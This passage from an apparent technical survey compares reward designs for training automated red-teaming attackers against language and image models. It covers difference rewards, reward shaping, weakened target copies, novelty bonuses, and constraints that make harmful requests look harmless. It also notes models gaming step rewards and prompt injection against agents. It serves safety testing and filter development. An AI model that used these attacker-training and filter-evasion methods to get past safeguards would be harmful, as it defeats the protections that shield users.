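| Reply to the rewrite | Advantage with a stored refusal at 0 | New reply to the seed | Difference | Advantage with new replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.34 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.19 |
| 0.3 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.32 |
| 0.5 | +0.45 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −1.45 |
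| 0.7 | +1.34 | 0 | 0.7 | +1.33 |

The third rewrite goes from a modest advantage to the lowest in the group. The second goes from below average to above average, although neither of its scores changed. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyses this effect for group-relative training. In a group of G attempts, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is about 2.6 for eight attempts. An extreme faulty reward therefore can't be recognised as extreme from its advantage, while the advantages of the unaffected attempts move closer together.

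If the two errors have equal standard deviations, the difference between the scores is less noisy than a single score only when the errors' correlation is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation in the earlier example falls from 0.20 to 0.13. Random variation is unlikely to be correlated between two separately sampled replies, but a classifier may well make the same error on both. If it adds 0.15 to the score of any text with medical vocabulary, and both texts contain some, the difference is unaffected.

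When every rewrite in a group has the same topic, the group average already removes any bias tied to that topic. The subtraction helps more when the attacker chooses a new topic for each attempt, or when a tester compares pairs from different seeds.

### Adding up changes over a conversation

In a conversation, a designer can reward each turn for the change in the unsafe score since the previous turn. Let u₀ be the score at the start and u_T the score after the last turn. Without discounting, the rewards add up to

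(u₁ − u₀) + (u₂ − u₁) + … + (u_T − u_T₋₁) = u_T − u₀

Every score in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels (a telescoping sum), as in the chain of rewrites that Sakib and colleagues score. A conversation that goes from 0.1 to 0.8, back to 0.1 and up to 0.8 again earns 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.7 = 0.7, the same as one that goes straight from 0.1 to 0.8.

If negative changes count as zero, falls no longer cancel rises, and the same conversation earns 0.7 + 0 + 0.7 = 1.4. Each further fall and rise adds another 0.7, so the attacker does best by steering the target back to harmless subjects and then repeating the attack. The same problem appeared in a 1998 reinforcement learning experiment, in which a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect rewards indefinitely.

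Adding up absolute scores has a related flaw, because ten turns at 0.8 add up to 8 even if nothing new happens after the first. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in mathematics, described in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct answers and also for each reasoning step that a second model rated highly. The model learned to pad its solutions with pointless steps, some just a single word or an emoji. Accuracy on a set of competition problems was 30.6% with the answer reward alone and 11.2% after one round of training with the step scores added.

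Gao and colleagues then replaced each step's score with the difference between it and the next step's. These differences add up to the first step's score, so extra steps add no reward. Accuracy returned to 30.7%, which suggests that the subtraction removed the exploit but taught the model little beyond what it had learned from the answer reward. Dividing the reward by the number of steps is riskier, since *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that responded by putting a whole solution into one step.

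### Potential-based reward shaping

The theory behind these results is older than language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a goal. They assign every state of the task a number called its potential, Φ. In a red-teaming conversation, the state is the text so far and the potential could be its unsafe score. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

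F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to an existing reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. They also proved that other kinds of bonus can change it, unless the designer knows more about the task. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, adds that for one common family of algorithms, this kind of shaping is equivalent to giving the learner different starting estimates. A poor potential can therefore slow learning down, even though it doesn't change the goal.

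The γ inside the formula is easy to leave out, but without it the attacker can be rewarded for going in a cycle. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a conversation's score goes from 0.1 to 0.8 and back to 0.1. Discounting the plain differences gives a total of 0.70 − 0.63 = 0.07, a small positive reward for ending where the conversation began. With γ in the formula, the total is 0.62 − 0.64 = −0.02, a small penalty.

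The theorem applies when the differences are added to a reward that already defines the task. When they are the whole reward, they define the task, and the attacker learns to maximise the last score minus the first. This may not be what the tester wants. If the target gives harmful instructions in the third turn (scored 0.9) and refuses in the fourth (scored 0.05), the total reward is close to zero even though the user already has the instructions.

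Rewarding only increases in the highest score so far would solve this. The refusal would then carry no penalty, and repeating the same harmful answer would earn no reward. The path 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.8 would still earn 0.7. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for coding agents, which earn credit only the first time they open a relevant file.

Cui and colleagues also reward changes in test results, so an agent that breaks working code to repair it later is penalized first. For agents that build a whole program, they cap the reward for one step at a gain of three tests and the penalty at a loss of six. The higher cap on losses helps, but an agent could still gain by breaking nine tests at once and repairing them three at a time, because it would lose 6 and gain 9. In red-teaming, unsafe scores never change by more than 1, so a designer usually doesn't need such caps.

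The training algorithm must also divide credit among the turns. Suppose conversation A has scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and conversation B has 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. If each turn receives credit only for its own change, B's opening move gets 0.5 and A's gets 0.1, although A ends higher. *SocialRL* (2026) describes a common remedy in group-relative training. The algorithm normalises the rewards of all turns in all conversations together, then credits each turn with its own normalised reward plus the discounted later ones. With the mean subtracted, but without discounting or dividing by the standard deviation, A's opening move gets +0.10 and B's gets −0.10.

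### A weakened target as a source of signal

Rewarding the change in score at each turn doesn't help much if the target refuses everything, because replies scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 give differences of zero. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) reports the same problem in reasoning tasks, where the difference between neighbouring steps was zero at most positions. Its solution is to find the next significant change within a few steps and pass some of the credit back, which works only if a change eventually comes.

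Yes-or-no rewards make the shortage worse because the attacker learns only from groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of N attempts contains both with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N. With eight attempts per group, that is about 8% of groups at a 1% success rate and about 83% at a 20% success rate.

*AUTO-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gets more signal by testing each prompt on both the real target and a weakened copy, which was fine-tuned on harmful examples so that it refuses less often. A prompt earns 0 if the weakened copy gives a safe reply, 1 if only the weakened copy gives a harmful one, and 2 if both do. The attacker can therefore earn reward on the weakened copy before it has broken the target. Like a difference reward, this reward uses two scores, but it adds them instead of subtracting one from the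 other.

The AUTO-RT paper warns that its bonus does not have the form of a potential difference, so the guarantee of Ng and colleagues doesn't apply. For example, a strategy that always breaks the weakened copy but never breaks the target earns an average reward of 1.0, while one that breaks the copy half the time and the target 40% of the time earns 0.9. Training would favor the first strategy, even though it is useless against the real target.

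The choice of weakened copy therefore matters. Liu, Zhou and their co-authors train a series of copies on more and more harmful data. They look for prompts where one copy gives a harmful reply but a weaker copy gives a safe one. Such a reversal suggests that the extra training has damaged the model in ways unrelated to safety. They choose the last copy before reversals become much more common. In their tests on six targets, copies weaker than this did not produce better attacks.

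The researchers measured success on harmful requests held out of training, averaging over each method's 100 best strategies. Early termination, the system's other component, penalises repetitive strategies and unfaithful rewrites before the prompt reaches the target.

| Target | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the weakened copy | With early termination too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 17.8% | 35.2% | 55.4% |
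| Gemma 2 2B | 6.2% | 25.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.1% | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 14.6% | 15.0% |

The weakened copy helped a lot on some models and hardly at all on Llama 3 8B. It also made the strategies more similar in meaning on seven of the ten targets in this comparison. A denser reward helps an attacker find a strategy that works, but doesn't encourage it to look for others.

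### Why attackers repeat themselves

A difference reward is the same for the hundredth copy of a successful pair as for the first. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why attackers settle on a few prompts. Reinforcement learning keeps raising the probability of whatever has worked, and the usual reward doesn't encourage the attacker to try new prompts.

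A formula in *Active Attacks* shows how strong the pull is. When training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, with weight β, the ideal attacker writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose two rewrites were equally likely before training and earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. The first becomes about 20 times as likely as the second at β = 0.1, and more than three million times as likely at β = 0.02. Subtracting a fixed seed's score from both rewards leaves these ratios unchanged. A larger β preserves more variety, but Hong and colleagues found that increasing it made the attacks much less effective.

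Their alternative is a novelty reward, a bonus for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording or meaning. They also reward randomness in the attacker's choices. When the target's task was to continue a film review, their attacker drew about as many toxic replies from it as ordinary reinforcement learning did, with much more varied prompts. When the task was to follow instructions, the attacker's prompts were both more effective and more varied. Rewarding variety in the target's replies worked less well, because an attacker can get different replies from prompts it has already tried many times.

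*RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared five reinforcement-learning attackers under the same conditions, four of them with a form of novelty reward. Its main score combines the toxicity of the reply with the novelty of the prompt, and excludes gibberish. None of the five scored above 0.5. Methods that set a limit on gibberish generally did better than those that treated readability as another term in the reward or ignored it. The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as both attacker and target, so the ranking may not hold for current systems.

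*Active Attacks* changes the target instead. At regular intervals, it fine-tunes the target to refuse the prompts that have worked so far, then restarts the attacker from its original state. The old prompts now get little reward, so the new attacker has to find others. To compare this with the same training method against a fixed target, the paper fine-tuned one copy of a target on each method's prompts, then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. Prompts from the changing-target method succeeded 31.28% of the time, compared with 0.07% for prompts from the fixed-target method. Retraining the target added 78 minutes to 22.5 hours of training, or about 6%.

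The usual measures of variety can miss the problem. With the fixed target, the attacker's prompts looked varied by cosine distance, which measures how much texts differ in meaning, but many asked how to find somebody's home address. *Active Attacks* therefore also counts how often prompts fall into different categories of harm. AUTO-RT's results show the opposite mismatch. Using the weakened copy made strategies against Vicuna 13B more alike in meaning, but after the researchers trained the target to resist the first set, a second round of attacks succeeded 56.2% of the time, compared with 21.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

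For an attacker that rewrites seed prompts, the novelty reward should apply to the method of rewriting. Prompts based on different seeds look different even if the attacker uses the same fictional frame for all of them, so a bonus for unusual prompts may reward variety that came from the tester's seeds. AUTO-RT avoids this by using one model to write general strategies and another to apply them to particular requests, and by measuring how similar the strategies are.

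Retraining the target pushes the attacker toward new attacks only if the reward depends on the target's replies. A reward based on the difference between prompts stays the same however well the target learns to refuse, so it gives the attacker no incentive to change its attacks. If the reward is based on the difference between replies, the tester also has to regenerate the stored replies to the seed prompts after each round of retraining. An outdated seed reply still cancels out within a group of attacks from the same seed, but it gives the wrong baseline for comparing seeds or applying a gate.

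## Requiring the original prompt to look safe

Subtracting a prompt's unsafe score is one way to favour attacks that look harmless, but most published systems enforce this requirement separately. Some remove unsafe-looking prompts from the data, some add a penalty for them to the score, and some reject certain attacks after the attacker has written them. Systems also differ in whether the tester's starting text or the attacker's finished prompt has to look safe.

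Besides getting past filters and giving clearer evidence against the target, harmless-looking prompts are worth finding because ordinary users might write something similar.

### The prompt's score as a predictor

In 2023, Lee and colleagues used the prompt's own offensiveness score to decide which prompts to send. Their method, Bayesian optimisation, suits problems where each trial uses a lot of resources. The search first sends the target a random sample from a large pool of ready-made messages. A statistical model then learns to predict how offensive an exchange will be from a numerical summary of the message. The search sends the most promising messages next, favouring ones that differ from earlier successes, and updates the model after each batch.

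In one version, the summary includes the message's offensiveness score. The statistical model learns from the results whether offensive messages lead to offensive exchanges, and how strongly. The method itself neither rewards nor penalises a high score.

Unsafe-looking prompts can be either more or less likely than others to produce unsafe output. In one experiment, GPT-3 continued opening sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection. When the researchers picked the 10,000 most toxic openings, 24.0% led to toxic output, compared with 34.1% for a random choice. The Bayesian search reached 50.6% without the prompt's score and 59.1% with it. But with the chatbot BlenderBot, picking the most offensive messages worked better than random choice in all five pools. Including a fixed bonus or penalty for unsafe-looking prompts in the reward means assuming the direction of the relationship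 in advance.

Lee and colleagues also ran a test in which every message had to look harmless, so they removed all messages that the classifier marked as offensive. Their strongest method edits messages by replacing a few words, so they also checked the edited messages and sent only those that passed. The table gives the share of 20,000 messages that led to an offensive exchange with BlenderBot. A language model wrote the messages in the first pool, and those in the second come from a dialogue dataset.

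| Method | Generated pool, all messages | Generated pool, harmless only | Dialogue pool, all messages | Dialogue pool, harmless only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Highest offensiveness score first | 7.8% | 3.1% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Bayesian search, no edits | 12.4% | 6.4% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Bayesian search with word edits | 41.2% | 15.6% | 45.0% | 21.2% |

The condition cut the best method's success rate by more than half in both pools. Part of the drop is probably due to how the study counts successes. The score covers both the message and the reply, so an offensive message can make an exchange count even if the chatbot's reply is mild. Excluding offensive messages removes most of these cases, so the lower figures better reflect the chatbot's own behavior.

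The second row shows a weakness of a pass-or-fail condition. After the filter, "highest score first" selects the messages closest to the threshold, and in the generated pool these still succeeded about five times as often as randomly chosen ones. This kind of condition doesn't reward a search for finding clearly harmless messages over borderline ones that also pass. A tester can lower the threshold, but this discards more of the pool.

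### A penalty for toxic prompts

Mehrabi and colleagues include the prompt's toxicity in the objective. Their attacker is a language model that receives no further training. It reads an instruction and four example prompts, writes another prompt in the same style, and sends it to an image generator. If either of two classifiers labels the image unsafe, the new prompt becomes a candidate to replace the lowest-scoring example. Later prompts resemble the remaining examples. *ARES* (2026), a later red-teaming system, uses this feedback loop as a baseline.

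Let I be the sum of the two image classifiers' probabilities and t the toxicity of the prompt. With the condition switched on, each example's score is

I + 0.5 × (1 − t)

Suppose the weakest example has I = 1.6 and t = 0.9, for a score of 1.65. A new prompt with I = 1.3 and t = 0.1 scores 1.75 and replaces it, even though its image is less clearly unsafe. Without the toxicity term, the old example would stay. The system requires the image to be unsafe, but it only favors harmless prompts. The toxicity term adds at most 0.5, so a highly toxic prompt still stays if its image scores are high enough.

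The tests covered the image generator Stable Diffusion and four versions of it with increasingly strong safety measures. Each attack ran for 1,000 rounds. Prompts with a toxicity of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

| Target | Toxic prompts, no penalty | Toxic prompts, with penalty | Unsafe images, no penalty | Unsafe images, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 82.7% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 53.6% |
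| Weak safety | 43.6% | 0.0% | 84.7% | 98.2% |
| Medium safety | 11.5% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 72.7% |
| Strong safety | 1.2% | 0.5% | 86.8% | 70.0% |
| Maximum safety | 18.8% | 1.8% | 36.2% | 21.6% |

The penalty nearly eliminated toxic prompts, but its effect on success is less clear. Success fell by 40 points on the unprotected model and rose by 13 on the version with weak safety measures. With strong safety measures, almost no prompts were toxic even without the penalty, yet success fell by 17 points. The penalty also applies below the 0.5 threshold, which may explain some of that drop, but results probably also vary a good deal between runs. The comparison uses a single set of starting examples. It also counts repeated prompts as separate successes. In the main experiments, which had no toxicity penalty, the same selection method succeeded 90.8% of the time against the version with medium safety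 measures, but only 30.8% of its prompts were unique.

A low toxicity score is also weak evidence that a prompt looks harmless. Toxicity classifiers respond mainly to abusive language, and a prompt can describe a gruesome scene in neutral words. The attacker started from openly violent and sexual examples, so it is unlikely that 98.8% of its prompts against the strong version were innocent requests. The result does show that a toxicity filter would have let nearly all of them through.

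Another experiment varied how many of the four starting examples produced an unsafe image. The attacker succeeded more than 40% of the time when none did and more than 90% of the time when two did. It can therefore work from fairly mild examples, but a tester who requires them should expect fewer successes in the same number of rounds.

A weighted penalty is most useful when a tester wants to adjust the balance between prompt toxicity and success. If every prompt has to pass a particular filter, it is simpler to run the filter and discard the prompts that fail.

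### A harmless opening followed by likely text

Hardy and colleagues study language models that have not yet had chat training and only continue a text. Each test begins with an ordinary passage from Reddit. The attacker adds text and the target continues it, for up to three turns. The researchers want to find failures that could occur in normal use, so the attacker's text should be something the target could plausibly have written itself.

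If s is the text so far, a the attacker's addition and r the target's continuation, the reward is

R = α × u(r) + ζ × u(a, r) + γ × log P(a | s) / n

The first term scores the target's continuation. The second scores the addition and the continuation together, to catch harm that appears only in the combination. In the third, P(a | s) is the probability that the target assigns to the attacker's addition, and n is the number of tokens in the addition. This average log-probability is negative and becomes more negative as the addition gets less likely. The weights α, ζ and γ set the importance of each term.

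In the main experiment γ was 0.25. The trained attacker's additions had an average log-probability of −3.67 per token, which lowers the reward by 0.92. Text from an untrained model averaged −3.07, which would lower it by 0.77. The trained attacker therefore lost about 0.15 more reward on likelihood in exchange for more reward from the two safety terms. AdvPrompter, an earlier method without a likelihood term in this comparison, averaged −4.42, which would lower the reward by 1.10.

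During training, the attacker writes two additions to the same opening, the target continues both, and the algorithm makes the addition with the higher reward more probable. The opening's unsafe score would cancel out if it were subtracted from both rewards, as it does with a fixed seed, but filtering the openings changes which texts the attacker trains on. The researchers started with 3,103 Reddit samples and kept those with an unsafe score below 0.5, so that the attacker, rather than the opening, would have to cause the unsafe continuation.

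The target in the main test was Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama Guard 3 supplied all the unsafe scores, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Source of the added text | Continuation unsafe | Addition and continuation together unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Model fine-tuned on RealToxicityPrompts | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| AdvPrompter | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| Human-written hostile messages | 3.0% | 2.7% |
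| Untrained model | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The trained attacker succeeded about five times as often as the next best method. All the figures come from one random seed, so the size of the lead is uncertain. A separate table of transfer tests adds to this uncertainty. A Llama attacker against a Llama target reached a mean unsafe score of 0.227 in that table, compared with 0.425 in the main experiment. The text it added was also more probable than in the main experiment, so the settings may have differed.

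A more basic limit is that the filter checks the opening but not the text the attacker adds. The joint score exceeded the threshold 18 percentage points more often than the score for the target's continuation alone. So in at least 18% of exchanges, the continuation looked safe by itself, and the pair was flagged only when the attacker's addition was included. In the printed examples, the attacker follows neutral openings with its own profanity or explicit sexual content.

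The reward can favor an openly harmful addition over a harmless one. Suppose α and ζ are both 1 and two additions are equally likely. The first is openly harmful and the target continues it safely, so the continuation scores 0.05 while the pair scores 0.90. The second is harmless and draws a borderline continuation, and both scores are 0.45. The harmful addition earns a reward of 0.95 and the harmless one earns 0.90. The likelihood term doesn't correct this, because an insult can be a very likely continuation of a Reddit thread. To require harmless additions, a designer would have to score the addition separately and then subtract that score or use it as a gate.

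Raising γ makes the attacker's text more natural but produces fewer unsafe continuations. Yet for every method compared, the more likely additions were also more successful. Both findings can hold because training only for unsafe output pushes the attacker towards odd text, even if the oddness isn't what makes an attack work.

Likely text is also useful for training after the test. Hardy and colleagues trained GPT-2 to prefer an untrained model's text to the attacker's. When another attacker tested it, the mean unsafe score of its replies fell from 0.082 to 0.046 with one set of starting prompts and from 0.160 to 0.076 with a second. The method therefore suits developers who need examples of failures close to ordinary text, but it is less suitable for showing that a target turns harmless messages into harmful replies.

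### Images and text that look harmless separately

Chatbots that accept images can receive a photograph and a question that each look harmless but together form a harmful request. In *CrossGuard*, Zhang, Li and Lu (2025) built an attacker called ImpForge to produce such pairs, then trained a safety classifier on them.

ImpForge starts with 5,000 openly harmful written requests. Software picks out words from each request for things that can appear in a picture and finds a related photograph in a public collection. An OpenAI model checks that the photograph contains nothing malicious. The attacker, which is trained with three rewards, then rewrites only the text, because generating new images would take much more computation.

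The safety reward is the probability, 1 − u(p′), that Llama Guard assigns to "safe" when it reads only the rewritten text. This reward ranks rewrites of the same request in the same order as the reversed prompt difference that Sakib and colleagues use. The seed is openly harmful here, and the requirement to look safe applies to the finished prompt.

An attacker could maximise the safety reward by changing the subject. The semantic reward discourages this by measuring how close the combined meaning of the photograph and new text is to that of the original request.

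The overlap reward favours text that doesn't repeat what the photograph shows. The formula takes each word's similarity to the photograph, subtracts 0.2 and replaces negative results with zero. The reward is 1 minus the average of these values. If four words have similarities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the values are 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the reward is 0.875. Replacing the first word with a vague one whose similarity is 0.1 raises the reward to 0.975. The pair then depends more on the combination of text and photograph, because the text no longer names the object in the photograph.

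None of the three rewards uses a target's reply, so training needs no target queries, and the same pairs can test many systems. But training also gives the attacker no information about which pairs work. Zhang and colleagues tested the pairs after training on three chatbots from 2024 and early 2025 and on two systems that detect unsafe requests.

| System | Success with the original request and photograph | Success after rewriting |
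|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.2% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.8% | 70.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0% | 44.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (detector) | 47.6% | 97.2% |
| HiddenDetect (detector) | 4.0% | 71.4% |

The increases are large, but for the chatbots they measure how often replies lack a refusal, whether or not those replies are harmful. A reply from GPT-4o or Claude counts as a success if it contains none of a list of standard refusal phrases. For Qwen, another model checks whether the reply contains a refusal or a safety warning. If a rewrite has lost its harmful meaning, the chatbot will answer it normally and the attack will still count as a success. In one printed example, GPT-4o responds to a rewritten question about some tools with what looks like ordinary product information. Scoring the reply's content would expose such cases, because a harmless reply scored at 0.05 to a harmless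 prompt scored at 0.05 has a reply-minus-prompt gap of zero.

Zhang and colleagues' classifier provides better evidence that the pairs are useful. They tested it on 167 human-written pairs in which the image and text are harmless separately but not together. The classifier missed 60.33% of these attacks when trained without ImpForge's pairs and 5.39% when trained with them. The generated pairs must therefore share important features with the human-written ones, although this doesn't establish that every generated pair is harmful. A classifier can also miss fewer attacks by flagging too much. The researchers report that theirs still passes most ordinary questions about images, but that is a fairly easy test compared with harmless questions that closely resemble the attacks.

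A reward for harmless-looking parts suits developers of input filters, who need many examples that existing filters miss and can check the examples' meaning later. The reward is a poor measure of a chatbot's safety unless someone also grades the chatbot's replies.

### Rejecting prompts that already contain the harm

Wallace and colleagues often start from a harmless conversation when they train GPT-Red on harmful requests. In their example, a user is getting help with a software bug, and the attacker tries to turn the conversation towards writing malware. Attacks use a single message or build up over several turns. The target trains in parallel to keep the attacker's reward low by refusing or answering safely.

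Two checks limit which attacks can earn the reward. One rejects messages that don't resemble a plausible user conversation, and its purpose is similar to that of Hardy and colleagues' likelihood term. The other rejects attacks that already contain disallowed content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The stated reason is that the reply would give the user no materially new information.

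This second condition is narrower than a limit on the prompt's unsafe score because both of its parts must hold. The invented attempts below show the difference. With the gate, the reward is the reply's score if the prompt scores below 0.5. The last column applies the content check as Wallace and colleagues describe it.

| Attempt | Prompt's score | Reply's score | Reply minus prompt | Gated reward | Content check |
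|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless wording that draws a harmful answer | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | Accepts |
| Open request for harmful instructions | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | Accepts |
| Harmful passage to translate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0 | Rejects |
| Harmful passage with a request to supply a missing step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0 | Accepts |

Subtraction and the gate treat the last three attempts almost alike, although only the translation returns what the user already had. A target that answers an overt request for harmful instructions has a serious fault that a tester using either formula would hardly notice. The content check keeps such failures in the results, but it doesn't encourage harmless wording, so it can't replace the other conditions when the tester wants attacks that pass an input filter.

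The check also requires judging which changes are superficial. A summary of a long harmful document adds little information, but it may make the content much easier to use. An unsafe score can't show whether such a change is superficial either. Wallace and colleagues enforce their rules with ordinary code and language-model judges. They call this enforcement highly effective, based on a qualitative assessment. Most of GPT-Red's published success rates are for a different type of attack, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack an AI agent, so they provide little evidence about how well this check works.

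An invalid attack receives a reward of zero. This check removes the reward only from the attempt that fails, whereas a gate on a fixed seed affects the whole group. Suppose four attempts would earn 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, averaging 0.55. If the second is only a request for translation, its reward becomes zero and the average falls to 0.325. That attempt goes from 0.35 above average to 0.325 below it, so group-relative training would make such messages less likely.

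### Paying for prompts that look unsafe

*Red-Bandit* instead rewards requests that look unsafe. Its attackers receive a description of a harmful behaviour and write a request for it in one of ten styles, such as slang, role play or a historical setting. The reward is 1 if Llama Guard labels the request unsafe and 0 if it labels it safe. This stage does not involve the target. During testing, a selection rule mostly picks the styles that have drawn unsafe replies from the target so far and occasionally tries the others.

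The paper scores the prompt because doing so saves target queries and may produce attackers that work on many models. The reward also works as a rough faithfulness term, since an attacker that falls back on asking a harmless question gets no reward. But it doesn't reward the attacker for disguising a harmful request, and a target that refuses openly harmful requests will refuse many of the prompts this reward favours.

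Training on this reward nevertheless improved results against Llama 3.1 8B. With styles chosen at random and one attempt per goal, the success rate rose from 38.5% for the untrained attacker to 55.8% for the trained one. With the selection rule instead of random choice, the rates were 50.9% and 58.7%. The test counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so these figures have the same weakness as ImpForge's.

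A larger experiment compared three rewards. One scored only the prompt, one scored only the target's response, and the hybrid weighted the two equally. The attacker first learned from 80,000 example attacks, then trained with one of the rewards on 4,948 harmful behaviours. In the test, it made up to 20 attempts at each of 200 goals. A goal counted as a success if a separate classifier judged any of the target's responses harmful.

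| Reward | Success on Llama 3.1 8B | Success on Qwen 8B | Similarity between prompts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 56.0% | 82.0% | 0.673 | 24 hours |
| Response only | 46.0% | 76.0% | 0.693 | 42 hours |
| Hybrid | 58.5% | 77.5% | 0.684 | 40 hours |

The clearest advantage of the prompt reward is speed, because training on responses took 75% longer. The differences in success rate are less clear. The hybrid's 2.5-point lead on Llama is five goals out of 200. The prompt reward's ten-point lead over the response reward is about twice the standard error if the goals are independent, and the table doesn't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

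Counting a goal as a success if any of 20 attempts works also favours attackers that write varied prompts. The prompt reward produced the least repetitive prompts, so some of its lead may come from variety instead of stronger individual attacks. The response reward may have produced too few successes to learn from early on, and the prompt reward is likely to produce too few failures later. If 95% of an attacker's prompts earn the reward, only about a third of groups of eight prompts contain both a success and a failure.

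*Red-Bandit* acknowledges that its training data overlapped with the test set. The paper argues that the comparison is still fair because all three attackers had the same overlap, although the absolute success rates may be too high. That argument assumes the overlap helped each attacker equally, but an attacker rewarded for writing recognisably harmful requests could gain more from having seen similar requests in training. The test goals are also slightly unclear, because the text names the HarmBench list while the table's caption names AdvBench, a version of which supplied the training behaviours. In a separate experiment on HarmBench, the researchers avoided the overlap by training on behaviours that differed from the test goals.

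None of the three rewards favours prompts that look harmless. The hybrid adds the prompt's unsafe score to the reply's, whereas the reply-minus-prompt gap would subtract it. With yes-or-no labels, an openly harmful request that the target refuses earns 0.5 under the hybrid but would earn −1 under the gap. The experiment therefore can't show whether, or by how much, requiring prompts to look harmless would lower the success rate.

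The prompt reward is a reasonable choice for training a broad set of attackers cheaply, especially when the target is expensive to query or not yet available. It also helps check whether a model refuses plainly harmful requests written in many styles. If a system filters incoming messages, the prompt reward trains the attacker to write the prompts that the filter is most likely to block.

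## Keeping the request the same through the transformation

An attacker that can rewrite a request in any way can easily get a high difference reward by starting from a harmless request and adding the harm itself. Suppose the seed asks for a letter to a neighbour about a fence and has an unsafe score of 0.03. The attacker turns it into a request for a letter threatening the neighbour, which scores 0.92. The prompt difference gives a reward of 0.89, regardless of how the target replies. If the target writes the letter, the reply difference is also high, but the tester learns only that the target writes threats on request, which a direct request would have shown.

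A filter that admits only safe-looking originals doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't limit the rewrite. It even increases the possible reward, since a low starting score leaves more room for the score to rise.

Intent drift can also make a request less harmful. Suppose faithful rewrites of a harmful seed get a harmful reply scoring 0.95 one time in ten and a refusal scoring 0.02 otherwise, for an average of 0.11. A softened version that asks about the general topic might get a borderline reply scoring 0.55 every time. Under an absolute reward, the attacker's average reward would then be about five times as high for the softened version, even though it drops the seed's request.

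### A bonus for keeping the label

Self-RedTeam, the system in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trains one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites seed prompts, half of them harmful and half benign. The attacker gains a bonus b if the classifier gives the rewrite the same label as the seed, and loses b if the label changes. This is meant to keep a balance of harmful and benign prompts, so that the defender can't do well by refusing everything.

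Apart from terms for refusals and formatting, the attacker's reward is

R = ±h ± b

where the attacker gains h for a harmful reply and loses h for a harmless one. Suppose rewrites that keep the label get a harmful reply with probability p, and rewrites that change it do so with probability q. The average rewards are h(2p − 1) + b and h(2q − 1) − b, so changing the label pays more whenever

h(q − p) > b

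With h = 1, p = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the bonus has to exceed 0.7 for rewrites that keep the label to earn more than rewrites that change it. At b = 0.5, rewrites that keep the label earn −0.30 on average, while those that change it earn 0.10. The gap between q and p can be large for benign seeds, because a target rarely gives a harmful reply to a benign request.

The paper's theoretical section treats faithfulness as a constraint on the attacker and the bonus as a soft penalty for breaking it. The penalty approaches a true constraint only as its weight grows, which fits the calculation above.

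The training results suggest that the bonus can be too weak. When the attacker trained against a fixed target, the share of rewrites that kept the seed's label fell to about 60%. An attacker that ignored its seeds and always wrote harmful requests would score 50%, because half the seeds are harmful. The fixed-target attacker seemed to ignore its seeds much of the time, since it kept returning to a few topics, such as disinformation campaigns, when given 1,000 different seeds. The paper's ablations (experiments that remove or change one component) vary which roles train and whether the model reasons before it answers. None removes the bonus, so its separate effect is unknown.

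A two-way label also misses most changes of meaning. In one printed example, the seed asks what led to the rise of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, and the rewrite asks which cryptic prophecy triggered the civil war. Both questions are benign, so the rewrite would keep the bonus. In another, the attacker declines to rewrite the same seed and offers to help with something else, a reply that a classifier would probably also label benign.

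A request can also become more harmful while its label stays the same. A seed about exploiting people in need becomes a request for a specific fraud against people who have lost their jobs, and the attacker's written reasoning describes the added context as making the request more harmful. The attacker's instructions require it to stay on topic and keep the original request, but the bonus depends only on the label.

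### Why a product blocks what a sum allows

A graded faithfulness score can register smaller changes than a label can. Its effect depends on how the designer combines it with the harm score. The table uses invented scores to compare an average, a product and a gate that gives the harm score as the reward only if faithfulness is at least 0.5.

| Attempt | Harm | Faithfulness | Average | Product | Gate |
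|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different request, harmful reply | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Unchanged seed, refused | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 |
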